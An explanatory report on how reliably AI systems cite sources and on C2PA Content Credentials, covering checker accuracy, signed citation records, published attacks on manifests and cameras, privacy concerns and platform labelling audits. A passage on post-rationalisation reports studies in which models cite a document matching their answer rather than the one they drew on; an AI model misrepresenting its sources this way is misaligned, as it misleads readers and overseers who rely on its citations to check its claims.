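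Reported accuracy also depends on how a study counts partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,649 citations that AI agents made to real biomedical papers. A language model judged that 37.4% of the cited papers fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% were the wrong paper. The success rate is therefore 37%, or 84% if partial support counts. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025), an earlier audit of AI search and research tools, found citation accuracy of 40–80%, depending on the system.

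### A signed citation record

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an AI-written report to test whether other models would detect them. One altered sentence says that a Taylor series, a tool for approximating functions, is a finite sum of terms, but the online calculus textbook it cites defines the series as an infinite sum.

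To let readers check such sentences, an AI company could have the server that downloads web pages for its model attach a signed record to each citation. No standard prescribes the layout below, but developers could build it from a verifiable credential and PROV's vocabulary.

```
{
  "sentence": "The Taylor series is a finite sum of terms.",
  "source": "address of the textbook page",
  "passageHash": "hash of the textbook's definition",
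  "retrieved": "2026-11-12T09:14:00Z",
  "model": "name and version of the model",
  "signer": "did:web:ai-company.example",
  "signature": "signature on everything above"
}
```

The sentence is wrong, but it passes every check. The reader's software finds that the signature is valid and that the company is on its trust list. It then opens the textbook page and hashes the definition, and the result matches the record.

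| Error | What the record exposes | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | The server never downloaded such a page, so an honest server has nothing to sign | A dishonest company can sign a record for a page it made up |
| The link fails | The company states that the page was there at 9:14 on 12 November, so the reader needn't assume that the model invented it | What the page said, unless someone kept a copy |
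| The source is real but doesn't support the sentence | Which passage the reader should compare with the sentence | Whether the passage supports the sentence |

The record helps against invented sources only if the server fills in the address, hash and time itself. If the model supplies them and the server signs whatever it receives, the model can invent all three. The server still has to get the link between each passage and its sentence from the model, because it doesn't know which sentence the passage belongs to. Some of the technology already exists. Anthropic's Citations API, which Onweller and colleagues mention, returns the exact passage in a source document that a citation refers to.

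### Having used a source and being supported by it

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that contains this answer. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from its training and then looked for a document that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The document supports the answer in both cases, but the citation shows where the answer came from only in the first. A model could also garble a definition from a textbook and cite the page it used, even though that page contradicts its answer.

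To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues added a few words from a model's cited answer to a different document and asked the question again. When the altered document was one that the model had identified as relevant but hadn't cited, the model now cited it in up to 57% of cases.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model and better controls. Their model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available. This happened to 9–15% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions and to 3% on a set of web pages. They also tested three search agents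 that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The training made little or no difference, and one agent did slightly worse than the original.

The controls matter because a high raw rate can mean very little. In one version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan added the words to documents that the model had already cited for some other sentence. The model cited 79–90% of them again, but it had cited all of them before the change, so the high rate doesn't show that the added words had any effect. Even with controls, the test shows only that matching words can attract a citation, not what the model relied on for its original answer.

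An overseer may need to know which sources a model used or which sources support its claims. A doctor deciding whether to believe a sentence about a drug needs a source that supports it, and it hardly matters whether the model used that source. Someone investigating why the model gave dangerous advice needs to know what it used, even if that was a joke on a web forum. PROV's `wasDerivedFrom` relation covers only use. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents' records, adds a separate relation for support. The signed citation record shows only that the server had downloaded the passage, which establishes neither use nor support.

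### How well programs check support

Nobody can read every source that an AI system cites, so companies and researchers use other models to check them. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five such checkers on the same set of AI-written answers. The most lenient found about 3% of the citations unsupported and the strictest about 18%. They also compared the checkers with human judgments on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages:

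| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

None of these checkers would be accurate enough to run unattended. AttrScore accepts almost half of the unsupported claims, while GPT-4o, now an old model, rejects more than half of the supported ones. Much of the difference comes from how strict each checker is. When Goo and colleagues adjusted three of the checkers to catch the same share of bad citations, the three performed about equally well.

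Goo and colleagues therefore propose setting the threshold from human-labelled examples. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations, and a checker has given each a score for how well supported it looks. To catch 90% of such citations, the checker flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest of those scores. If a new unsupported citation resembles the 99, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among them, so the checker has at least a 90% chance of flagging it. This guarantee doesn't limit how many supported citations the checker flags by mistake. It also fails if the new citations are harder to judge than the examples, so a hospital could not rely on a threshold set using computer science papers.

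Newer models do better, but they still can't reliably judge whether a source supports a claim. Leung and colleagues asked eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to make this judgement for 624 claims and their citations. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected citations and has a maximum of 1. The differences between models were within the margin of error, so the more expensive models were not clearly better. The test was deliberately hard, since only 18% of the citations supported their claims.

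Checking whether a source supports a claim seems to be easier when the checker has a short quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model judged whether verbatim quotations supported medical claims. It agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 89% of 70 pairs, and the annotators agreed with each other on 91%. Law looks much harder. In *GANDR* (2026), a checker with four possible verdicts matched two law-trained annotators only 46% of the time, on items where the two had agreed with each other. Often the checker and the annotators both thought that a claim lacked support but disagreed about what was wrong with it. The studies also differ in subject and scale, so the quotations may not explain the whole gap. AI companies would probably make their citation records easier for both people and programs to check if they included the passage as well as the hash.

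### Paywalls, changing pages and archived copies

A checker also has to retrieve the source. In a larger test that Rao and colleagues ran on three models, 7–17% of the links led to sites that refused the automated request, mostly those of academic publishers. Nearly all of these pages opened in a real browser, but a program that doesn't allow for this would count them as broken. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a study of AI advice on orthodontics, found that a similar mistake, counting failed database lookups as missing references, raised the measured rate of bad citations from 74.2% to 89.8%.

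Even an honest checker with a browser may see only the abstract of a paywalled paper and conclude that a claim has no support, when the evidence is in the full text. An AI company with a subscription could sign a hash of the paragraph it used, but a reader without a subscription would have no text to check it against.

If the textbook's publisher rewrites the definition, the new text's hash will no longer match the one in the record. The reader can then tell that the text has changed but can't recover the old version from the hash. Even changing straight quotation marks to curly ones breaks the match, so the software would have to convert the text to a standard form before hashing it, as RDF signers do with their data.

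An archived copy solves much of this if someone saves it when the model reads the page. The company's server could have the Wayback Machine do this. A reader could later hash the passage in the archived copy and compare the result with the signed record. If the two match, the archive and the company recorded the same text, and neither could have changed its version afterwards without the other's help. But archives have gaps, and they usually can't save what is behind a paywall.

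The textbook's publisher could prove what the page said by digitally signing it, but few publishers do this. The web's ordinary encryption lets the company's server confirm that it is connected to the publisher's site, but doesn't leave a signature that the server could show to anyone else. Readers therefore have to rely on the company or an archive for a record of the page.

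## How Content Credentials work and how they have been attacked, 2019 to 2026

Publishers rarely sign web pages, but some makers of cameras and image software now sign pictures. According to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, the company built its first prototype of such a system in 2019. Adobe launched an industry campaign with the same aim that year, and both companies helped found C2PA in 2021. C2PA's specification covers video, audio and some kinds of document as well as pictures. C2PA calls each signed record a manifest.

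### From an image generator to a reader's screen

Suppose Dana's newspaper wants a picture of a burgled shop to go with her story. A designer generates one with an AI tool, crops it in a photo editor and puts it on the newspaper's website. If both programs support Content Credentials, the file reaches the reader with two manifests. Simplified, they look like this:

```
Manifest 1, signed by the image generator
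  Assertions
    Actions:        created (source: trainedAlgorithmicMedia)
    Hard binding:   hash of the original picture
  Claim:            list of the assertions, with a hash of each
  Claim signature:  signature on the claim
  Timestamp:        3 November 2026, 10:02

Manifest 2, signed by the photo editor
  Assertions
    Ingredient:     manifest 1 (parent, passed validation)
    Actions:        opened, cropped
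    Hard binding:   hash of the cropped picture
  Claim:            list of the assertions, with a hash of each
  Claim signature:  signature on the claim
  Timestamp:        3 November 2026, 10:40
```

Assertions are the signer's statements about the picture. C2PA defines 20 standard ones and lets companies add their own. Every manifest needs a list of actions and a hard binding, a hash that ties the manifest to one exact file. The long word in manifest 1 is a press-industry term for the output of a trained model. The claim contains a hash of each assertion, so a single signature on the claim protects them all.

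Ingredients preserve the picture's history. When the editor opens the picture, it validates manifest 1 and stores it inside manifest 2 with the validation result. An ingredient can be a parent (the picture that somebody edited), a component (a picture placed inside another) or an input (something used to make the picture, such as a prompt).

The reader's software starts with the newest manifest:

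1. It checks the signature on the claim with the public key in the editor's certificate.
2. It follows the certificate's chain to an issuer on C2PA's trust list, and uses the timestamp to confirm that the certificate had not expired at the time of signing.
3. It hashes each assertion and compares the results with the claim.
4. It hashes the picture and compares the result with the hard binding.

The software can also check the generator's signature on manifest 1, but it can't repeat the fourth step for that manifest because the uncropped picture isn't in the file. It has to rely on the editing program's record that the picture passed. A malicious editing program could therefore attach the generator's genuine manifest to a picture the generator never made.

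The manifest usually sits inside the picture file, and a hash can't cover the bytes that contain it. The signer therefore lists an exclusion range, which the validator skips when it checks the hard binding. C2PA also lets signers put other data in this range, such as the place where a photographer took a picture, so that they can delete it later without breaking the signature.

### Recovering a lost manifest

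If a social network shrinks the picture and drops both manifests, a reader may still be able to find them through a soft binding. C2PA allows two kinds, watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark is an identifier that the signing program hides in the picture by changing the pixels slightly. A fingerprint is a value that a program computes from what the picture looks like, without changing it, and a slightly altered copy gives the same or a similar value. In both cases, somebody has to store a copy of the manifest in an online repository, where a program can look it up.

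Different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found by matching fingerprints. C2PA runs no central repository and leaves the choice of watermark to each company. In September 2025, its members were still discussing how a program should find the right repository.

The recovered manifest belongs to the original picture, so its hard binding won't match the shrunken copy. The reader learns that a very similar signed picture exists, but the hash can't show whether the network only shrank the original or somebody also painted out a face.

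### What C2PA kept from the W3C standards

| | W3C's standards | C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| What something came from | PROV's `wasDerivedFrom` and `used` | Ingredients |
| What happened | PROV activities | Actions |
| Who was responsible | PROV agents, who can act for one another | The signer, with no delegation |
| Format | Usually linked data | Mostly CBOR, with JSON-LD allowed in places |
| Keys | Often found through DIDs | Certificates like those of websites |
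| What the signature covers | Canonical statements or exact bytes | Exact bytes |

C2PA says it made these choices because it prefers established technology. Certificates of this type have been used for over 30 years, and PDF files have carried them since 2000. Signing exact bytes also avoids canonicalisation, which can take a validator many seconds on some small files.

In return, the newspaper gives up easy searching and a standard way to record delegation. Its PROV records used shared names for things, so it could find every output derived from a faulty dataset with one SPARQL query. It would have to convert a folder of Content Credentials before it could do the same. Manifest 1 can show that a certain AI tool made the picture, but the core specification has no counterpart to `actedOnBehalfOf` for recording that the designer asked for it on the newspaper's behalf.

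### Why version 2.0 left out personal identity

In early versions of the specification, people and organisations could identify themselves in a manifest, which could also hold W3C verifiable credentials about them. C2PA removed this from the core specification in version 2.0, in January 2024. According to C2PA's security guidance, the specification "no longer defines how identity must be expressed". How far a name in a manifest can be relied on now depends on which outside specification was used to add it. The signer is normally a product, such as a camera or an editing program, or the company that runs it.

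Privacy and practicality were probably both reasons. A name in every file would put some photographers in danger. An issuer can examine one camera model and then certify thousands of cameras of that model, but confirming the names of millions of photographers is a separate business with its own rules.

A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, took over the work on identity. Its specification lets a photographer add a signed identity assertion to a manifest. The assertion can be a verifiable credential from a service that has checked the photographer's identity, so part of W3C's work returned as an optional feature.

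### The trust list and the conformance programme

Someone has to decide which products can be trusted to issue credentials for pictures. In the early years, this was done rather loosely. One verification website apparently displayed Leica's badge for a homemade certificate that merely had "Leica" in the name.

C2PA used an interim, unofficial list of signers until 2025, when it opened a conformance programme. Certificate issuers and makers of signing programs or validators can apply. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they follow the specification, and C2PA publishes the names of those it accepts. It also defines security levels for signing programs. The certificate issuer records the level in the product's certificate, so that validators can distinguish well-protected signers from weak ones. According to *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*, a guide by the software company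 SoftwareSeni, C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, and DigiCert and SSL.com were among the first issuers to join the new list.

### The 2026 security analysis

C2PA promises that a validator will detect any tampering with the manifest and any change to the file outside the exclusion range. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that C2PA achieves neither of these security goals, and that it also fails at three further goals that such a system needs to meet.

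Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member works at the US National Security Agency. Neal Krawetz, who runs a photo-forensics service, has published evaluations of C2PA since 2021, and the software engineer Goedecke describes him as apparently leading the campaign against it. This possible bias is a reason for caution about the study's overall verdict, but it matters less for the individual failures, most of which the team demonstrated with files and public validators.

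Golaszewski and colleagues studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and the first version of the conformance programme. They also built a formal model of the core protocols, including the exchange with the timestamping service. In this kind of analysis, a program works out how a validator could accept a record when an attacker can intercept and replace messages but can't break the cryptography. In the model, a validator always ends up with the same assertions as the signing program, but not always the same timestamp.

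| Goal | Does C2PA promise it? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect tampering with the manifest | Yes | Validators accepted signatures from keys known to be compromised |
| Detect changes outside the exclusion range | Yes | The same |
| Agree on the timestamp | No | Someone can replace it unnoticed |
| Get the same result from every conforming validator | No | Validators contradicted each other about the same picture |
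| Detect any change to the file | No | Someone can alter data in the exclusion range |

The timestamp problem comes from the order of signing. The timestamping service signs the claim signature after the camera or editor creates it, so nothing the camera or editor has signed refers to the timestamp. Someone can therefore replace the timestamp, and validators display the new date without a warning. An honest timestamping service certifies only the current time, so the replacement makes a picture look newer than it is. Someone could use this to pass off an old photograph of a riot as today's.

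Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put a photograph's location in an exclusion range. When the team changed the location, a conforming validator displayed the false one and reported no problem. Other pictures failed validation without any attack. An unchanged image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but not a year later. By comparison, US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months. A trusted timestamp can prevent such validation failures, but someone has to add one in time.

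The compromised keys are the most serious finding, because they account for the failure of both promises. C2PA makes the revocation check optional to protect privacy, since asking an issuer about a certificate reveals to the issuer that somebody is examining a file signed with it. It also forbids the older kind of downloadable revocation list. Golaszewski and colleagues think this ban works against privacy, because a downloaded list, like W3C's status lists, protects it better than a query to the issuer. C2PA recommends that signing programs fetch proof at the time of signing that the certificate has not been revoked and store it in the manifest, but that proof can't reveal a key theft discovered a month later.

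How bad the result looks depends on what counts as tampering. In the abstract of a February talk with the same title, Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) wrote that C2PA does achieve its limited goal of revealing changes to the assertions. According to the April study, C2PA fails to achieve that goal. Both views are defensible, because the signature works as intended while the key is secret but protects no one once a thief has the key and validators don't check for revocation. The second situation is the one for an overseer to plan for.

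C2PA does not seem to have published a direct reply to the study, but it adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3, released in January 2026. Google also adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

C2PA had answered earlier critics in September 2025, partly by distinguishing its specification from the products that implement it. On this view, a faulty validator is a reason to have a conformance programme, not a fault in the standard. But the validators that contradicted each other had passed the programme. The study found that C2PA certified products largely on their makers' own reports, without examining how the products worked, and had set no security requirements for validators. C2PA's published security requirements cover signing programs.

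### Cameras that sign pictures they didn't take

An AI company signs its pictures on servers it controls, but a camera that signs pictures is in the hands of its owner, who may be the forger.

In 2025 Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image as if it were a photograph the camera had taken. SoftwareSeni's *How to Build C2PA Signing Into a Cloud Media Pipeline* dates this to September and attributes it to a flaw in the camera's built-in software. The camera produced a genuine signature, so the attack did not require breaking the signature or stealing Nikon's key.

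Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November. SoftwareSeni reports that Nikon revoked every C2PA certificate it had ever issued, which would also have invalidated honest photographers' pictures. Timestamps can't restore trust in those pictures, because a forgery made before the revocation could have an equally genuine timestamp. The EU faced a similar choice over forged COVID certificates.

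Many months later, Golaszewski and colleagues submitted Horshack's image to two conforming validators. Adobe's reported the signature as valid. The other, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid but did not mention the revocation. So a photographer with a Nikon could lose the benefit of a real signature while the forgery that caused the revocation still passed on Adobe's site.

Better hardware makes this kind of forgery harder. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that nobody can have high confidence in records from an ordinary offline device. A computer's owner can usually replace any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. The report recommends that device makers put the signing program and its key in protected hardware that the owner can't alter.

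Young and colleagues are more hopeful about phones, which keep programs well separated and can provide attestation, signed evidence that the camera app is running unmodified. Their view now looks optimistic, because Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image that passed as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds C2PA's highest security rating.

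### A valid manifest on a watermarked AI image

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested a simpler deception, in which the signer leaves information out of the manifest. They generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL and used Meta's Pixel Seal to hide a 256-bit watermark in each. They then signed two copies of every image, one with a manifest disclosing that a model had created it and the other with a manifest that listed only an edit by "PhotoEditor/2.0" and didn't mention AI.

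All 1,000 manifests had valid signatures. The team uploaded one of the images to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking website. The site identified the image as AI-generated when it carried the accurate manifest. When it carried the misleading one, the site showed a human edit and nothing about AI, although the watermark was still in the pixels, because the site doesn't check for watermarks. Watermark detectors don't read manifests either.

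The proposed remedy is to run both checks and compare the results:

| Manifest | No AI watermark | AI watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | No evidence either way | Evidence of AI origin, without a history |
| Valid, discloses AI | The manifest is the only evidence | The two agree |
| Valid, doesn't mention AI | The manifest is the only evidence | The two contradict each other |

Nemecek and colleagues applied this rule to 3,500 test files, seven versions of each of the 500 images, and it classified every file correctly. One version had neither a watermark nor a manifest, one had only the watermark, one had the honest manifest and one had the misleading manifest. For the other three, the team compressed the image, cropped it slightly or imitated a screenshot, then added the misleading manifest. The detector counted a watermark as present if it recovered at least 75% of the bits.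 It recovered about 50% from unmarked images, as expected by chance, and at least 90% from marked ones.

The perfect score came from an easy test. The rule only compares two results, so it was bound to be right whenever the watermark detector was, and the detector only had to find a single robust watermark after mild changes. The team also wrote the misleading manifests itself and signed them with a home-made certificate, so the website displayed a warning that it didn't recognise the issuer. The experiment shows that the validator doesn't flag the contradiction, but not how often commercial editing programs produce one.

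C2PA's rules are also a little stricter than the experiment suggests. Nemecek and colleagues say the specification doesn't oblige signers to disclose AI, but according to C2PA's guidance for implementers, a manifest for newly created content must give the type of source. This requirement didn't apply to the misleading manifest because it listed an edit instead of a creation. An editing program could produce a similarly misleading manifest by accident if it opened an AI image that had already lost its original one.

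The test included no real photographs, where the cross-check could do the most harm. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026) found that Google's watermark detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector. If those photographs had carried accurate camera manifests, the rule would have reported a contradiction for each. A contradiction is a good reason for a person to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the manifest or the watermark result is wrong.

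### Combining manifests, watermarks and fingerprints

Young and colleagues asked how much a validator can conclude from all three methods together. Microsoft has a stake in C2PA, but their report is frank about the weaknesses. They assumed that a company generates and signs a picture on secure servers, adds a watermark, and stores the manifest and a fingerprint. They then listed what a validator might find after various attacks and errors. For example, the watermark might be readable but lead to a manifest with the wrong hash. Of 60 possible combinations, 20 justify high confidence, and they come down to two situations:

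- The file has a valid manifest from a trusted signer, and the hash matches.
- The manifest is missing or damaged, but a watermark leads to a stored copy, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

A fingerprint never justifies high confidence, and Young and colleagues recommend it only for investigators who can compare the pictures themselves.

The hash has to match even when a watermark has recovered the manifest. Recovery therefore helps if somebody removed the manifest and left the image data alone, but not if a social network shrank the image, which was the main case C2PA offered soft bindings for. Young and colleagues would give such results to forensic teams and withhold them from the public, who might trust them too much. This seems sensible for a label on a news feed, but it means ordinary readers often won't be able to see the recovered history.

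The report also describes "reversal" attacks, which make a real picture look synthetic or a synthetic one look real. Suppose a photograph shows police beating a protester. Someone who wants to discredit it retouches a patch of sky with an AI tool and circulates the result. The tool correctly records that AI modified the image. A website that labels the image just "AI" will mislead its readers, even though every statement in the manifest is true. Young and colleagues suggest showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the edited area, so readers can see that only the sky changed.

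An attacker who can query a watermark detector freely can learn from its results how to defeat it, so Young and colleagues want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before companies open their detectors to the public. The cross-check that Nemecek and colleagues propose would need access to the detector for every common watermark, which makes it harder to deploy than their experiment suggests. Young and colleagues also expect that the most capable attackers, such as governments, will be able to defeat all three methods.

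AI-based detectors, which look for traces of generation rather than a deliberate mark, can help when a picture carries no record. Microsoft's researchers guess that the best detectors might be right about 95% of the time on known generators if nobody is trying to fool them. Young and colleagues warn that people will trust the best detectors most, so the rare mistakes those detectors make may do the most damage.

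### Privacy

WITNESS, a human rights group that works with people who film abuses, worries about what Content Credentials reveal. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a hypothetical case from WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software with Content Credentials because her foreign distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. Later she films evidence of wrongdoing by a company and wants to give it to reporters anonymously. If the software adds her identity to each file by default and she has forgotten the setting, the footage could expose her without any hacking.

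This criticism comes partly from inside C2PA. The report's author, Jacobo Castellanos, co-chairs C2PA's task force on threats and harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jacobo Castellanos*. In *Human Rights In Standards*, Castellanos Rivadeneira (2025) draws on that experience to argue that standards bodies should assess harms thoroughly and keep overseeing a standard after they publish it.

*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a World Privacy Forum review, examines the metadata as a new source of data that others can store and use, as well as its links to outside repositories and identity systems. C2PA 2.0 only partly addresses this concern, because a name someone adds under the separate identity specification is still stored in the same file.

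A camera can use a new certificate for each photograph so that nobody can link two pictures by their certificates. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, compares WITNESS's concerns with the Maryland team's evidence and finds this safeguard insufficient, because the manifests still contained enough other detail, such as software versions and the order of edits, to link pictures to one device.

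Checking a picture can also reveal information about the person checking it. Websites that check uploaded files receive the file, its history, the user's internet address and the time. A journalist who checks a leaked photograph this way has shared it with the website's operator. Software can check the file on the user's own computer, but the Maryland team found that one such service still contacted a server every minute while the page was open. C2PA allows a program to recover a lost manifest by reading the watermark locally and sending only the identifier.

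McCollum also notes that the security failures sometimes limit the privacy risk. WITNESS fears that somebody could profile a photographer from years of signed pictures, but some signatures stop validating within a year. This is weak protection, because the details stay readable after the signature fails, and police compiling such a profile may not need the signatures to validate.

The two aims conflict most clearly over location data. A photographer in a war zone may need to delete it, while an editor wants to know that nobody has changed it. The exclusion range meets only the photographer's need. Golaszewski and colleagues propose handling such deletions with additional signatures instead.

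## Content Credentials on platforms and in law, 2023 to 2026

Few files on the open web carry manifests, so any security flaws or privacy risks in manifests affect few files. A reader sees a label only if a camera or AI tool writes the manifest, every program that handles the file keeps it, and the platform reads it and displays the result.

### Who signs

AI companies are ahead of most camera makers in adopting Content Credentials. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach them to media from their AI tools, according to the International Press Telecommunications Council, which writes metadata standards for news publishers (IPTC, 2026). Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reports that images from its Nano Banana Pro model carry them in the Gemini app, the developer service Vertex AI and Google Ads.

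Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, but when the online publication Indicator tested Meta's image generator in March 2026, the pictures didn't seem to contain manifests. According to IPTC, Meta labels the type of source with an older, unsigned tag in the file's ordinary metadata.

Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony sell cameras that can sign photographs, mostly to professionals. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photograph, while Samsung's Galaxy S25 signs only pictures edited with AI. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* calls Samsung's approach backward, because if every genuine photograph carried a record, nobody would need to prove that the others were fake. That is still far off. PetaPixel asked every camera manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 why the rollout was taking so long. The manufacturers were waiting for news publishers to use the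 system, and the publishers were waiting for more cameras.

France Télévisions already signs its daily news broadcasts. Other broadcasters are further from doing so. In a column for the Japanese site ITmedia, Kodera (2026) explains that a provenance record has to survive all the way from the camera to the viewer's screen. Adobe's Premiere can preserve it during editing, but the specialised programs that newsrooms use to cut reports can't. A broadcaster would also need to replace or update its video servers and encoders. IPTC estimates that a publisher's identity certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the expense to come from integrating signing into a newsroom's existing systems.

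### What TikTok, Apple and the UK government have promised

On 27 July 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had moved from general member to steering committee member. TikTok will help guide the specification and "help scale adoption". According to the announcement, TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own declarations. C2PA does not break this figure down or estimate how many AI-generated items TikTok missed. The announcement also sets no deadline and does not promise to label a certain share of uploads.

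Apple has built a separate system. Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image in September for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. It works in three steps:

1. The owner switches to a special mode, and the camera sensor restarts in a state in which its own software can't alter the picture. The sensor signs the raw data with a key that never leaves it.
2. The phone adds two signed times from Apple's timestamping service, one from before the photograph and one from after. If the phone last fetched a time at 14:00, takes the picture at 14:09 and fetches the next time at 14:10, the record proves that the picture dates from those ten minutes.
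3. If the owner wants a viewable copy, Apple's servers check the signatures, convert the raw data into an ordinary picture with as little processing as possible, and sign the result.

The owner can then edit the main photograph freely, and anyone who doubts it can compare it with the reference image. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from one phone. Apple (2026) criticises systems based on C2PA because viewers can miss a compromise anywhere in the editing chain.

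Signing at the sensor should make it much harder to get a camera to sign a picture it didn't take, as happened to Nikon. But someone can still photograph a screen that shows an AI-generated image. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomes the system but notes that Apple doesn't say whether its fraud checks look for this. Gregory runs WITNESS, which has argued for such a camera mode for more than a decade.

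Apple's commitments are narrow. The mode is optional, it was unavailable in China at launch, and users in the EU could view reference images but not take them. Apple also promised to add SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to most AI-edited pictures later in 2026. Apple did not commit to writing Content Credentials in either of its September announcements.

The UK government has committed to even less. On 6 October 2026, Government Communications announced in *Content Credentials* that it would trial the credentials on "some" digital content over "the next few weeks", but it did not commit to continuing afterwards. Readers who want to check a picture have to use an outside tool such as Adobe's.

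### Indicator's audits of five platforms

Indicator has twice tested what happens to AI-generated media after someone posts it. For the first audit, published in October 2025, it made 516 posts over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

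For the second audit, in March 2026, Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator created more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms. All but Instagram had improved. IPTC's analysis of the results shows which records each platform could read:

| Platform | Share labelled | Which records it read or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Read manifests from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's unsigned tag |
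| Pinterest | 67% | Read OpenAI's manifests and Meta's tag, but not Google's manifests |
| YouTube | About 50% | Read OpenAI's manifests, but not Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Read the tag on some of Meta's pictures, but no manifests |

LinkedIn and Pinterest have the same score because each missed one of the three generators. The percentages depend heavily on the mix of tools that Mantzarlis chose. LinkedIn would have scored 100% if he had used only OpenAI's and zero if he had used only Meta's. The audit therefore doesn't show that LinkedIn labels two-thirds of the AI-generated pictures its users post.

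The true share is probably lower on every platform, because all three companies mark their output in some way, while many other tools don't, including freely available models that people run on their own computers. But the audit is good evidence that these platforms miss many pictures that should be easy to label because the file itself is marked as AI-made.

### The IPTC crawl

IPTC downloaded images from websites, many of them news sites, and looked for manifests in them. Its *C2PA content credentials* reports that by the run of 1 July 2026 IPTC had analysed 6,845 images and found manifests in 15, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site, and without them the share is about 0.16%.

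Thirteen of the 15 manifests passed validation. One had expired, and one no longer matched its image, probably because the site's delivery network had recompressed it. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. None came from a camera maker, although the system was originally designed to prove that photographs are genuine.

The number of images with manifests rose from 4 in the run of 19 May to 15 in mid-June, and stayed there in July. With counts this small, a single news site that starts or stops signing can change the trend. The crawl also doesn't show whether a picture without a manifest never had one or lost it when the site made a smaller copy. It does show that a reader who downloads pictures from such sites will almost never find a manifest.

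### Where the label gets lost

A missing label can have several causes, and different companies would have to fix them.

| What goes wrong | Example | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody writes a record | Samsung's phone leaves ordinary photographs unsigned | Makers of cameras and AI tools |
| A program removes the record | A news site's software saves a smaller copy without the manifest | Publishers and platforms |
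| The platform ignores the record | Instagram doesn't read OpenAI's manifests | Platforms |
| The label is hard to see | A viewer has to open a menu or description to find it | Platforms |

An auditor who made the picture can tell these apart, because they know what was in the file before the upload and can download it again. Removing the manifest doesn't necessarily prevent a label. TikTok looks for manifests when a user uploads a file, so it could label the video even if it later served a copy without one. But viewers would have to trust TikTok's label, since they would have no signature to check.

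Publishers can prevent some of the losses themselves. According to IPTC, most delivery networks have a setting that preserves metadata, but a publisher also has to sign every size of a picture that its site produces. In *Generative AI content transparency*, Adobe promises to preserve the records within its own business software, but leaves their preservation elsewhere to other companies.

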